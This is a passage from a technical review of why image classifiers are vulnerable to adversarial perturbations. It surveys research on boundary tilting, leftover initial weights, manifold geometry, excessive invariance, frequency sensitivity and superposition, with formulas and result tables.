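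Their own explanation is geometric. Suppose natural images lie on a thin sheet in a much larger space. A boundary that cuts through the sheet can separate the classes well, but it also extends beyond the sheet. If it crosses at a right angle, the shortest path from an image across the boundary runs along the sheet, towards images of the other class. If the boundary is nearly parallel to the sheet, it can still cross in the same place and separate the same images, but it passes just above or below them.

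Let $\theta$ be the angle by which the classifier's weight vector leans towards a direction in which the images do not vary. Tilting it further, to $\theta'$, changes no label on natural images and multiplies every image's distance from the boundary by

$$\frac{\cos\theta'}{\cos\theta}$$

Tilting the boundary changes few labels even if the images vary slightly in the tilting direction. In an example with normally distributed data, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the other. Tilting from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of images. The same tilt also brings the boundary about six times closer, according to the formula.

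Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt of real classifiers as the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. For the 3s and 7s, the angle rose from about 4° with the strongest regularisation (a penalty on large weights) to 83° with very weak regularisation. Test error was lowest at intermediate penalties. With weak penalties, the weights leaned towards low-variance directions, the classifier overfitted its training images, and the perturbations looked like noise.

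An artificial dataset gave a similar result. Each image was half random noise and half plain black or white, and a classifier that ignored the noisy half had no adversarial examples. When 5% of the images were replaced with pure noise, a regularised classifier tilted by only 3°. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted every one of the noise images and tilted by 87°. (Nakkiran's black and white images with wrong labels had a comparable effect on a deep network.)

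Common preprocessing can cause the same problem. Whitening rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, which magnifies directions that contain almost nothing but rounding error. After whitening, the digit classifier still misclassified only 1.5% of the test set, yet an input change of about $10^{-18}$ was enough to make it misclassify. High accuracy is not evidence that a classifier responds only to informative directions.

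Tanay and Griffin suggest that overfitting also makes deep networks vulnerable, through a nonlinear form of tilting. They experimented only on linear classifiers, so this is a hypothesis. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) further conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would explain why perturbations made for adversarially trained networks stay closer to natural images.

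### Weights that training never changes

In the digit experiment, the weights never leaned towards directions with no variance at all, since these cannot help to fit the training data. A neural network, however, starts from random weights in every direction. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that these initial weights can leave a trained network vulnerable. They study a network with $m$ hidden units,

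$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(w_i \cdot x,\, 0)$$

whose sign gives one of two classes. A hidden unit is active when $w_i \cdot x$ is positive. The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- The data lie exactly in a flat subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space, which leaves $\ell$ dimensions perpendicular to all data.
- The weights $w_i$ start as independent normal values with variance $1/d$, a standard choice.
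- Gradient descent trains only the $w_i$. The output weights $u_i$ stay fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$.

Each update to $w_i$ is a weighted sum of training images, so it lies in the subspace. The part of $w_i$ perpendicular to the data therefore keeps its initial value, as the idle coordinates do in Case A. Here that initial value is random.

For an input with $k$ active units, the perpendicular part of the input gradient has, with high probability, a length of at least

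$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

If half the units are active and the data occupy a tenth of the dimensions, this is about 0.47 for any input size. But an image's length grows with $\sqrt{d}$ if its pixel values stay the same size, so the perturbation needed for a given change in the output shrinks relative to the image.

A large gradient does not prove that a successful perturbation exists, because units can switch on or off as the input moves. A second theorem constructs one. If the output is positive, the perturbation adds up the perpendicular parts of the weights for units with negative $u_i$ and subtracts those for units with positive $u_i$. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so this raises the inputs of the negative units without raising those of the positive ones. The length needed is at most

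$$8\sqrt{2}\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}$$

where $k'$ counts the active units that push against the current label. If $k'/m$ and $\ell/d$ stay fixed, this is a constant times the network's output. For the images closest to the boundary, the output grows no faster than $\log^2 d$, because training nearly stops once all images are classified with a comfortable margin. The perturbation is therefore much smaller than the image when $d$ is large. Its direction is the same for every image, apart from the sign.

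The second theorem also requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$. At the input size of CIFAR-10, this limits the theorem to networks with at most about eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of the proof. The bound on the gradient holds for any width.

The same reasoning leads to two remedies, smaller initial weights and weight decay. If the initial weights have standard deviation $\beta$, the perpendicular gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$, so reducing $\beta$ lowers this bound. With $\beta = 1/(d\sqrt{2})$, the gradient is so small that, to first order, a perturbation would have to be about as long as the image to change the classification. Weight decay gradually shrinks all weights, multiplying them at each step by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. Training on the data restores the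 useful weights but not the perpendicular ones. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, 50,000 steps shrink the perpendicular weights to about 8% of their initial size.

Experiments with three-layer networks support the first remedy. Melamed and colleagues reduced images of handwritten digits to the 32 directions with the most variance, then trained networks with smaller and smaller initial weights in the first layer. As the initial weights shrank, unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data subspace needed larger changes to the input, while attacks within the subspace were hardly affected.

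Natural photographs do not lie exactly in a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variance, but the images also vary slightly along the others. Training adjusts the weights along those other dimensions only slowly. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) argue that this slow convergence makes a network vulnerable to adversarial perturbations if the high-variance directions alone cannot separate the classes. The low-variance directions would then carry class information that the network has not learned to use properly.

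This is nearly the opposite of the overfitting account, in which weak regularisation let the digit classifier rely too heavily on low-variance directions. Haldar and colleagues attribute the problem to too little training along those directions. They recommend second-order optimisers, which compensate for differences in variance, and find that these improve robustness unless the network contains batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales internal values. They also note that reducing the dimension of the data has not made networks as robust as one would expect if surplus dimensions were the main cause.

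### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes how a curved boundary might end up close to all natural images. In this model, training first pulls the boundary towards the image manifold, the thin curved sheet on which natural images lie. It then forms shallow dimples in the boundary that put each training image on the correct side. The dimples can stay shallow because the score changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet, so the network can fit the labels without bending the boundary sharply. An attack only needs to push an image a short way off the sheet, through the bottom of its dimple.

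They could watch this happen in two and three dimensions. A small network's boundary settled close to a line or plane of training points within a few epochs, then bent around the points. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell quickly at first and then fluctuated. This is consistent with the model but does not show the boundary's shape.

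To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder. For each image, they found the directions in which small changes to the autoencoder's compressed code would move its reconstruction. They then split adversarial perturbations into a part along these directions and a part perpendicular to them. In handwritten digits, the part along the manifold made recognisable changes, such as opening the loops of an 8 to form a 2, but contributed little to fooling the network.

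*The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) reviews theory predicting that an attack confined to $m$ randomly chosen dimensions out of $d$ must be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as an unrestricted one to succeed. The table compares the results with this baseline, giving attack lengths as multiples of the unrestricted attack's length.

| Dataset | Manifold's share of dimensions | On-manifold share of the perturbation's effect | Length of on-manifold attack | Length expected in random dimensions |
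|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 2.0% | 8% | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2% | 4% | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 2.4% | 2% | 5.7 | 6.5 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the manifold's share of the effect roughly matches its share of the dimensions. On MNIST, its share of the effect is about four times its share of the dimensions. Only the CIFAR-10 network was harder to fool along the manifold than along the same number of random dimensions. So perturbations are mostly off the manifold because most dimensions are, and there is little sign that training makes networks especially sensitive to off-manifold changes. Even so, these networks clearly respond to such changes, whereas a network that responded only to natural variation would not.

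The approximate manifold is also too inaccurate to settle the question. The autoencoder's reconstructions were on average 7.88 away from the original images on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 away on ImageNet, while successful perturbations had lengths of about 0.3 and 0.15. (The squared errors in the same appendix imply distances closer to 0.6 and 3.9, which are still larger than the perturbations.) So some of the supposedly off-manifold directions may contain real image detail that the autoencoder lost, and Palacio and colleagues found that classifiers depend on this kind of detail.

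A direction perpendicular to the manifold at one image may still carry class information, because the manifold is curved and other natural images may differ along that direction. Perpendicular and uninformative directions are the same in the theorems of Melamed and colleagues only because the data there lie in a flat subspace.

Shamir and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation for how networks can learn from perturbed images with wrong labels. Suppose the original boundary passes just below every cat and just above every image of the other class. The attack pushes cats down through the boundary and the other images up. A new network trained on the shifted images could learn almost the same boundary, and would then classify ordinary cats correctly. The geometry does not guarantee this, because a flat boundary at the height of the original images would also separate the shifted ones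 but leave ordinary images undecided. The model also does not explain why perturbations transfer between networks, which Shamir and colleagues list as the main open problem.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found that attacks can succeed even when the altered images stay on the manifold, so not all vulnerability comes from directions without class information. To avoid relying entirely on an approximate manifold, they built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, using a program to shift, shear, scale and rotate the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They also used EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and photographs of faces, for which generative networks approximated the manifold of each class.

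For ordinary adversarial examples, they changed pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, using repeated gradient steps. For on-manifold examples, they left the pixels alone and changed the code $z$ from which a decoder produces the image:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big)$$

The result is always an image that the decoder can produce, such as a slightly rotated or bolder letter. The class stays fixed during the search, so an A should remain an A.

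On-manifold adversarial examples exist, but they were much harder to find. Ordinary perturbations left the manifold almost at a right angle. For the font letters, the closest point on the manifold to an attacked image was nearly always the original image. Random noise would behave in much the same way, as in the autoencoder experiments, because the manifold has so few of the 784 dimensions.

Stutz and colleagues trained the same network on between 250 and 40,000 images. More data lowered both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks. The two were strongly linked for the font letters and EMNIST, and less so for Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less realistic. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed with test error unless the network had been adversarially trained. A success rate close to 100% could hide a real difference, but the average size of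 the perturbations on the face photographs supported the same conclusion.

On-manifold adversarial examples are therefore essentially ordinary mistakes found by searching instead of sampling. Training on them improved accuracy, especially when data were scarce. The results for ordinary attacks are evidence against overfitting as the main cause of vulnerability, since more data should reduce overfitting. They better fit the explanation based on leftover initial weights, because additional images on the manifold do little to train weights perpendicular to it.

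### Evidence that a network leaves unused

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the opposite mismatch in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They define an invariance-based adversarial example as an image changed so that a person would assign it to a different class but the network's output stays the same.

To find such images, they built an invertible network, which outputs as many numbers as it takes in and loses no information. A few of the outputs, $z_s$, serve as class scores. The classifier ignores the rest, $z_n$, which they call nuisance variables. Because the network $F$ can run backwards, one can combine the scores of one image with the nuisance variables of another and compute the image that corresponds to the combination:

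$$x^* = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde{z}_n)$$

On ImageNet, the new image looked like the image that supplied the nuisance variables, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the other image. The network's error was 29.5%, similar to that of a ResNet-18. The effect is not limited to invertible networks, since a gradient-based search found similar images for a ResNet-152, with nearly identical scores.

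These images are weaker evidence of a separate failure than they seem. An image that looks like a dog but gets the scores of a cat is an invariance-based example if one starts from the cat, but an ordinary adversarial example, with no limit on the size of the perturbation, if one starts from the dog. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the difference as a change of reference point.

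Better evidence comes from a second classifier, which they trained only on the nuisance variables. It was even more accurate than the original classifier, so the discarded values contained plenty of information about the class. Standard training does not discourage this. For a label $y$, the total information divides as

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$$

Once the scores determine the label on the training data, the last term is zero and the loss provides no reason to use $z_n$. This is true even if $z_n$ also determines the label by itself, as the further coordinates do in Case B.

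A classifier that ignores surplus evidence makes more errors when the evidence it uses disappears. Jacobsen and colleagues added one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position revealed the class. A ResNet trained on these images made no errors on them, but its error rate was 73.8% on test digits without the pixel. The error rate of their invertible network was 57.1%, which fell to 34.7% when they changed the training loss to penalise any class information left in the nuisance variables. In another test, background textures revealed the class during training and were shuffled afterwards. The new loss reduced the error rate from 73.7% to 60.0%, but the network still depended heavily on the planted clue.

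Vision scientists call physically different stimuli metamers if a system processes them as equivalent, according to *MAME*, which describes a method for exploring metamers with feedback from people. The term applies to both people and networks. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied images and sounds that a network treats as equal to natural ones but that people cannot recognise. They concluded that networks and biological senses are invariant to different things. Salvatore and colleagues found a very wide range of inputs for a single class of a standard network, which is consistent with this conclusion.

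### When robustness goes too far

Adversarial training makes a network invariant to every input change within a size limit, which is a mistake when such a change alters the true class. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that adversarially trained networks were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) analysed why in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

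Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes people assign image $x$ to a different class. Training with a budget below $\epsilon^*(x)$ may leave the network vulnerable to larger changes that don't alter the class, while a budget above $\epsilon^*(x)$ trains it to keep its label even when the class has changed. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid both problems. But constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify a new image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

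Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the only image dataset for which networks were then robust to large perturbations. For each digit, their program searched for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it within an $L_\infty$ budget. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With a budget of 0.4, the label chosen by most people changed for 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

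The table shows how often networks agreed with the new human label on digits whose class had changed. The 0.3 column is based on a few dozen images at most.

| Network | Few pixels changed | $L_\infty$ budget 0.3 | $L_\infty$ budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, $L_\infty$ budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, $L_2$ budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

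The undefended network was far from perfect, but it did better than both robust ones in every column. Adversarial training also hurt performance on changes larger than its training budget, although it gives little protection against ordinary attacks of that size. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on changes of 0.3 or more.

Even a correct mathematical proof of robustness can be misleading, because it guarantees the original label even where a change to the image has made that label wrong. One network was proven to keep at least 87% of its test labels under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 63% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-edited ones. People kept the original label for exactly those shares of the images, so a network that never changed its answer would get the same scores.

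Such a network can still do well on the standard test set because the data contain patterns that are too robust. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which should be a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8 but is fairly predictive in MNIST, and remains so after a change of 0.4 per pixel. Training with shifted and rotated digits made robust networks agree with people more often, though those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

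It is less clear how much this matters for photographs. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is much smaller than the MNIST budgets. But Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and changes of 16/255 were enough to make a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Small objects are a particular problem under the $L_2$ norm because a small change can cover them up.

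Adversarial training does not increase every kind of invariance. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work on class scores, rather than final labels, which found that standard networks often give nearly the same scores to two images of different classes. Such pairs were hard to find for robust networks. A robust network can therefore retain more of what distinguishes two very different images than a standard network does, and still give the wrong label when a small alteration changes an image's true class.

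## Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency detail?

An image classifier may use fine detail that people overlook. If adversarial perturbations consisted mainly of such detail, a network that ignored it might become robust with little loss of accuracy.

Any image is a sum of wave patterns in which brightness rises and falls at a regular rate. Slow waves, or low spatial frequencies, make up the large areas of light and dark, and fast waves add edges and texture. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, computes the amount $g_k$ of each pattern $c_k$ in an image $x$:

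$$x = \sum_k g_k\, c_k, \qquad \|x\|_2^2 = \sum_k g_k^2$$

The second equation holds because the patterns are perpendicular and have length 1. It gives the share of a perturbation's squared length, or energy, at each frequency. The Fourier transform splits images in a similar way.

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) traces the belief that perturbations are high-frequency noise to two sources. People cannot see the perturbations, which suggests fine detail, and early defences that blurred or compressed images seemed to work. Most of those experiments used CIFAR-10, and the defences worked less well on larger datasets.

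A perturbation can also look like fine noise without favouring high frequencies. Only a quarter of the wave patterns that make up an image are in the lower half of the frequency range both horizontally and vertically, so a perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies has three quarters of its energy outside that region. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019), perturbations for a standard CIFAR-10 network were spread about evenly in this way. They were high-frequency only in comparison with photographs, which have most of their energy at low frequencies.

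### Classifying images that look empty

*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) splits CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original, and a high-frequency remainder, which looks nearly empty. The paper shows eight test images where a ResNet-18 labelled the original and the remainder correctly but the low-frequency part wrongly. These examples were selected, so they don't show that such images are common.

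They derive a conflict between accuracy and robustness from such images. If a network labels an image $x$ correctly but gives the image's low-frequency part $x_l$ a different label, then $x_l$ is an adversarial example. The network is therefore not robust at $x$ for any perturbation budget larger than the distance from $x$ to $x_l$. The argument does not cover smaller budgets.

A second experiment seems to contradict the first, but it does not show that high frequencies lack class information. A ResNet-18 trained only on low-frequency parts labelled 75.2% of ordinary test images correctly, while one trained only on the remainders scored 10.0%, the same as guessing. The second network had never been trained on the low frequencies that dominate an ordinary image. Yin and colleagues found evidence of the class at both ends of the spectrum when they trained and tested each network on ImageNet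 pictures filtered in the same way. Accuracy exceeded 50% on high-frequency remainders so faint that people could see them only after rescaling, and 30% on low-frequency versions that looked like blobs of colour.

Smoothing a network's filters makes it less sensitive to high frequencies but does not by itself make it robust, which suggests that attacks don't work only through high frequencies. Wang and colleagues smoothed the first layer's filters, without retraining, by adding to each weight the weights of its eight neighbours. In the strongest version, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Accuracy under an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, with a budget of 0.03, rose only from 0.3% to 8.6%, compared with 40.3% for adversarial training. They also found that adversarially trained networks tend to have smooth filters.

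### Sensitivity at each frequency

Yin and colleagues mapped a network's sensitivity by adding one wave at a time to test images and recording the error rate. On CIFAR-10 every wave had an $L_2$ length of 4, much larger than a typical adversarial perturbation. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. This explains why JPEG compression is a poor defence, since an attacker can use the frequencies that compression preserves.

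Training with random noise and adversarial training both made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies, but more sensitive to the very lowest. Accuracy on images with shot noise, a grainy high-frequency corruption, rose from 67.7% to 92.3% with noise training and to 82.8% with adversarial training. Accuracy on images with artificial fog, which mostly changes low frequencies, fell from 90.0% to 71.9% with noise training and to 72.6% with adversarial training.

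Training on low-frequency noise did not solve this problem. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise designed to have the same average spectrum as fog. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, where photographs have little energy, but not low ones.

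To find which frequencies attacks use most, Maiya and colleagues applied the DCT to input gradients and averaged the results over each dataset. For standard CIFAR-10 networks, the gradients were strongest at higher frequencies, but adversarial training shifted them to lower ones. For ImageNet and TinyImageNet, they were already strongest at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated them further. The pattern was the same for VGG-16, $L_2$ attacks and downsized ImageNet images.

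This need not conflict with the sensitivity map that Yin and colleagues made for ImageNet, where the standard network was again sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The map covers waves of up to 31 cycles per image, but a picture 224 pixels wide can contain up to 112, so much of what looks like high frequency on the map is low to middle frequency on the full scale.

Maiya and colleagues also trained networks on images with some frequencies removed. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Removing nearly all of the highest quarter had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10. On each dataset, the frequencies that attacks concentrate on are therefore roughly those that help classification.

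They attribute these differences to the dataset alone. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) also analysed input gradients by frequency and found that the training method and architecture matter too.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

The gradient describes only very small changes. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured how far an image must move before its label changes, using only a chosen set of directions $S$:

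$$\delta_S(x) = \arg\min_{\delta \in S} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x+\delta) \neq F(x)$$

Here $F(x)$ is the predicted label, and the margin in $S$ is the length of $\delta_S(x)$. They estimated the margin with a version of DeepFool restricted to perturbations in $S$.

They first tested the method on artificial data with 100 dimensions. The two classes differed along one direction, and the others contained only random noise. A deep network learned to classify the data perfectly. Its median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction, 12.4 when the search could use all 99 others, and 102 when it could use only a random set of three uninformative directions.

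The network is therefore not completely insensitive to the noise. One reason is that random contributions to the weights never cancel completely, as in the linear classifier trained on perturbed images. If the class averages lie at $\pm\epsilon$ along the informative direction and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, one training step on $N$ examples gives the weights along $S$ noise directions a combined length, relative to the informative weight, of about

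$$\frac{\sigma}{\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{S}{N}}$$

which shrinks as the training set grows but never reaches zero.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins on real images in blocks of neighbouring DCT frequencies, from lowest to highest. Networks for MNIST digits and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the margins were nearly uniform. Margins did not differ this way across random sets of directions, because almost every random set overlaps a little with the sensitive directions.

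### Flipping and filtering the training data

Short margins at low frequencies could come from the network's design instead of the data. To find out, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the altered images. The swap loses no information, but it makes the images unrecognisable to people. Accuracy stayed at 99.3% on MNIST and fell from 93.0% to 91.2% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it fell from 76.2% to 68.1%, perhaps partly because they stopped that training early.

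On MNIST and ImageNet the margins also flipped, so the short ones were now at high frequencies. This is strong evidence that the data largely determine where a network is vulnerable. The new margins did not exactly mirror the old ones, so the architecture may also have some influence.

In another experiment, the high frequencies were removed from the CIFAR-10 images, leaving only the lowest 16 of 32 in each direction. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained with and without the high frequencies.

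| Network | Trained on whole images, tested on whole | Trained on whole images, tested on filtered | Trained on filtered images, tested on whole | Trained on filtered images, tested on filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 61.40% | 85.16% | 84.81% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 46.99% | 85.47% | 84.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 27.45% | 89.67% | 88.51% |

Removing the high frequencies lowered the ordinary DenseNet's score by 66 points, so they are part of the useful input signal for this network. A DenseNet trained without them scored only about 3 points lower than the ordinary one on whole images. Most of the evidence at high frequencies is therefore redundant, like the further coordinates in Case B, even though the ordinary network relies on it.

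Training on filtered images also made the margins at high frequencies much larger. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained the ordinary DenseNet for a few more epochs on filtered images, its high-frequency margins grew in the same way, and its accuracy on unfiltered images was still 90.8%.

Case A and the theorems of Melamed and colleagues make this result surprising. The filtered images contain no high frequencies, so leftover initial weights could have kept the network sensitive to them. Weight decay may have removed those weights, since Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used it in all their CIFAR-10 training. Convolution may also matter. It applies the same small filters to every frequency, so training on low frequencies also changes the response to high ones. This would explain better than weight decay why a few more epochs were enough. The theorems concern fully connected networks, which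 do not share weights in this way.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks create boundaries only where they find features that distinguish the classes. Their MNIST results show that networks can also leave such features unused. Ordinary MNIST networks have long margins at high frequencies, but a ResNet-18 trained on digits without their low frequencies reached 98.7% accuracy on similar digits, so the high frequencies do contain features that distinguish the classes.

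These experiments favour the view that perturbations lie inside the useful signal, because when changes to the data moved the class information to other frequencies, the vulnerability moved too. But a block of frequencies contains many directions. Its margin is short if the network is sensitive to even one of them, and the class information could lie along others. Measuring margins by frequency therefore cannot rule out a smaller version of Case A within each block, or show that every perturbation changes a non-robust feature.

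### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training lengthened the margins most at high frequencies on all three datasets. This is odd because the standard network's high-frequency margins on ImageNet were already much longer than the perturbations used in training, and because the training perturbations on CIFAR-10 had almost all their energy at low frequencies.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain this with a second artificial dataset, in which a network can separate the classes using either a small gap along one direction or a pattern of alternating stripes along another. When the gap parameter was below 0.2, the network used the stripes and nearly ignored the gap. Above 0.5, it abruptly switched to the gap, and accuracy was 100% in both cases. Moving the training points slightly along one direction can thus greatly change the margin along another.

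They argue that adversarial training similarly shifts images at low frequencies, and so leads the network to abandon high-frequency features. The example shows that this can happen, but they could not identify the corresponding features in photographs.

Whether the training perturbations are low-frequency also depends on the data. Adversarially training networks on frequency-flipped CIFAR-10 moved the perturbations to high frequencies. The flip also reduced DenseNet-121's robust accuracy from 54.9% to 42.3%, even though the attacker's limits were equivalent.

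Maiya and colleagues restricted the frequencies of the perturbations used in training. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, giving more weight to low-frequency perturbations generally increased robustness and lowered clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first as that weight increased, then fell steeply, because the network also needed protection against high-frequency perturbations.

### Vision transformers and newer models

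Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked CIFAR-10 images and then gradually restored their frequencies from lowest to highest. For standard convolutional networks, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell to zero as the middle and high frequencies were restored. For three vision transformers, accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones even when only low frequencies were present. Adversarially trained convolutional networks were also vulnerable at low and middle frequencies.

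Image size may partly explain the difference between architectures. Standard vision transformers take images 224 pixels wide, and CIFAR-10 images enlarged to that size have little high-frequency content. Chen and colleagues also suggest that filtering out middle and high frequencies can effectively make convolutional networks less vulnerable. But their attacks did not account for a filter, and even against those attacks, accuracy peaked at only about 40%.

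CLIP, a model that matches images with text, seems most sensitive at middle to high frequencies. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that low-frequency attacks needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks with 2/255. The difference can nearly vanish with a larger budget. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested vision-language models at 8/255 and found that low-frequency attacks succeeded on 79.0% of samples and high-frequency attacks on 82.3%. Low-frequency perturbations may need a larger budget, and a filter that forces attackers to use them does not stop an attacker whose budget is large enough.

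Robust versions of CLIP do filter out some fine detail, but this is only part of what adversarial fine-tuning changes. According to *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), the fine-tuning shifts the first layer's filters towards low frequencies. It also makes the pattern of attention in the first transformer block almost the same for every image, with an average similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP.

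Relying less on high frequencies does not by itself make a network robust. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, fitted a linear classifier to the internal values of a diffusion model. The classifier's sensitivity to different frequencies resembled that of an adversarially trained network, but it was more robust than a standard classifier only against small perturbations, and it still needed adversarial training to be competitive.

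The most direct test of cause and effect is in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which studies networks trained to match activity in the human visual cortex, a method that makes them more robust. Across these networks and their controls, robustness correlated almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.98) with the share of perturbation energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image, the band people depend on to recognise objects. Robustness also rose with the share below 3.5 cycles (0.87) and fell with the share between 56 and 112 (−0.81).

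Shao and colleagues then tried to produce the same robustness by changing only which frequencies the networks rely on. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the wave positions outside a chosen band, so only that band kept its structure. Networks trained to rely on the 28 to 56 band became no more robust, and some became less so. Those trained to rely on low frequencies became only modestly more robust, even though this training changed their reliance on frequencies much more than matching brain activity had.

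## Does representing many features in few dimensions make a network vulnerable?

Frequency is a property of the image and does not depend on the network. Another explanation of adversarial perturbations is based on the network itself, specifically the number of features that a layer must represent. Capacity here means the dimension of a layer's representation, which is how many numbers the layer outputs for each image.

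Many researchers assume that a layer represents a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction. If feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and an activation $a_i$, the layer's output is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. The next layer can read feature $j$ by taking the dot product with $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

If the directions are all at right angles, the sum is zero and the readout equals $a_j$. But a layer with $m$ dimensions can have only $m$ such directions. If it represents more than $m$ features, some directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The sum is then the interference from the other features.

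Interference does little harm on ordinary images. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the dimension, so the overlaps can be small. Features are also usually sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most images, so few terms of the sum are nonzero.

An attacker can activate many features at once. Suppose a layer with 200 dimensions represents 400 features, with directions spread evenly. The squared overlaps of feature $j$ with all 400 features, including itself, then add up to 400/200 = 2. Its overlap with itself accounts for 1, which leaves 1 for the other 399, so a typical overlap is 0.05. If an ordinary image activates five other features at strength 1, their contributions mostly cancel and shift the readout of feature $j$ by about 0.11. If an attacker instead changes each of the other 399 features by only 0.05, always in the harmful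 direction, the readout shifts by $399 \times 0.05 \times 0.05$, or about 1, as much as if feature $j$ were fully present.

How much superposition helps an attacker depends on the norm used to limit the attack. If each feature activation can change by at most 0.05, changing feature $j$ alone shifts its readout by 0.05, and changing all 400 features shifts it by 21 times as much. If the $L_2$ norm of the change is limited instead, the advantage is only a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or in general the square root of the number of features per dimension. Both limits apply to activations, but a real attacker can only change activations by changing pixels.

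This mechanism lies between Case A and Case B, the two linear classifiers described earlier. Unlike the idle coordinates in Case A, the features that the attacker changes vary among natural images, and the network uses them. But they need not be evidence about feature $j$, whereas the attacked coordinates in Case B are evidence about the class.

### Toy models

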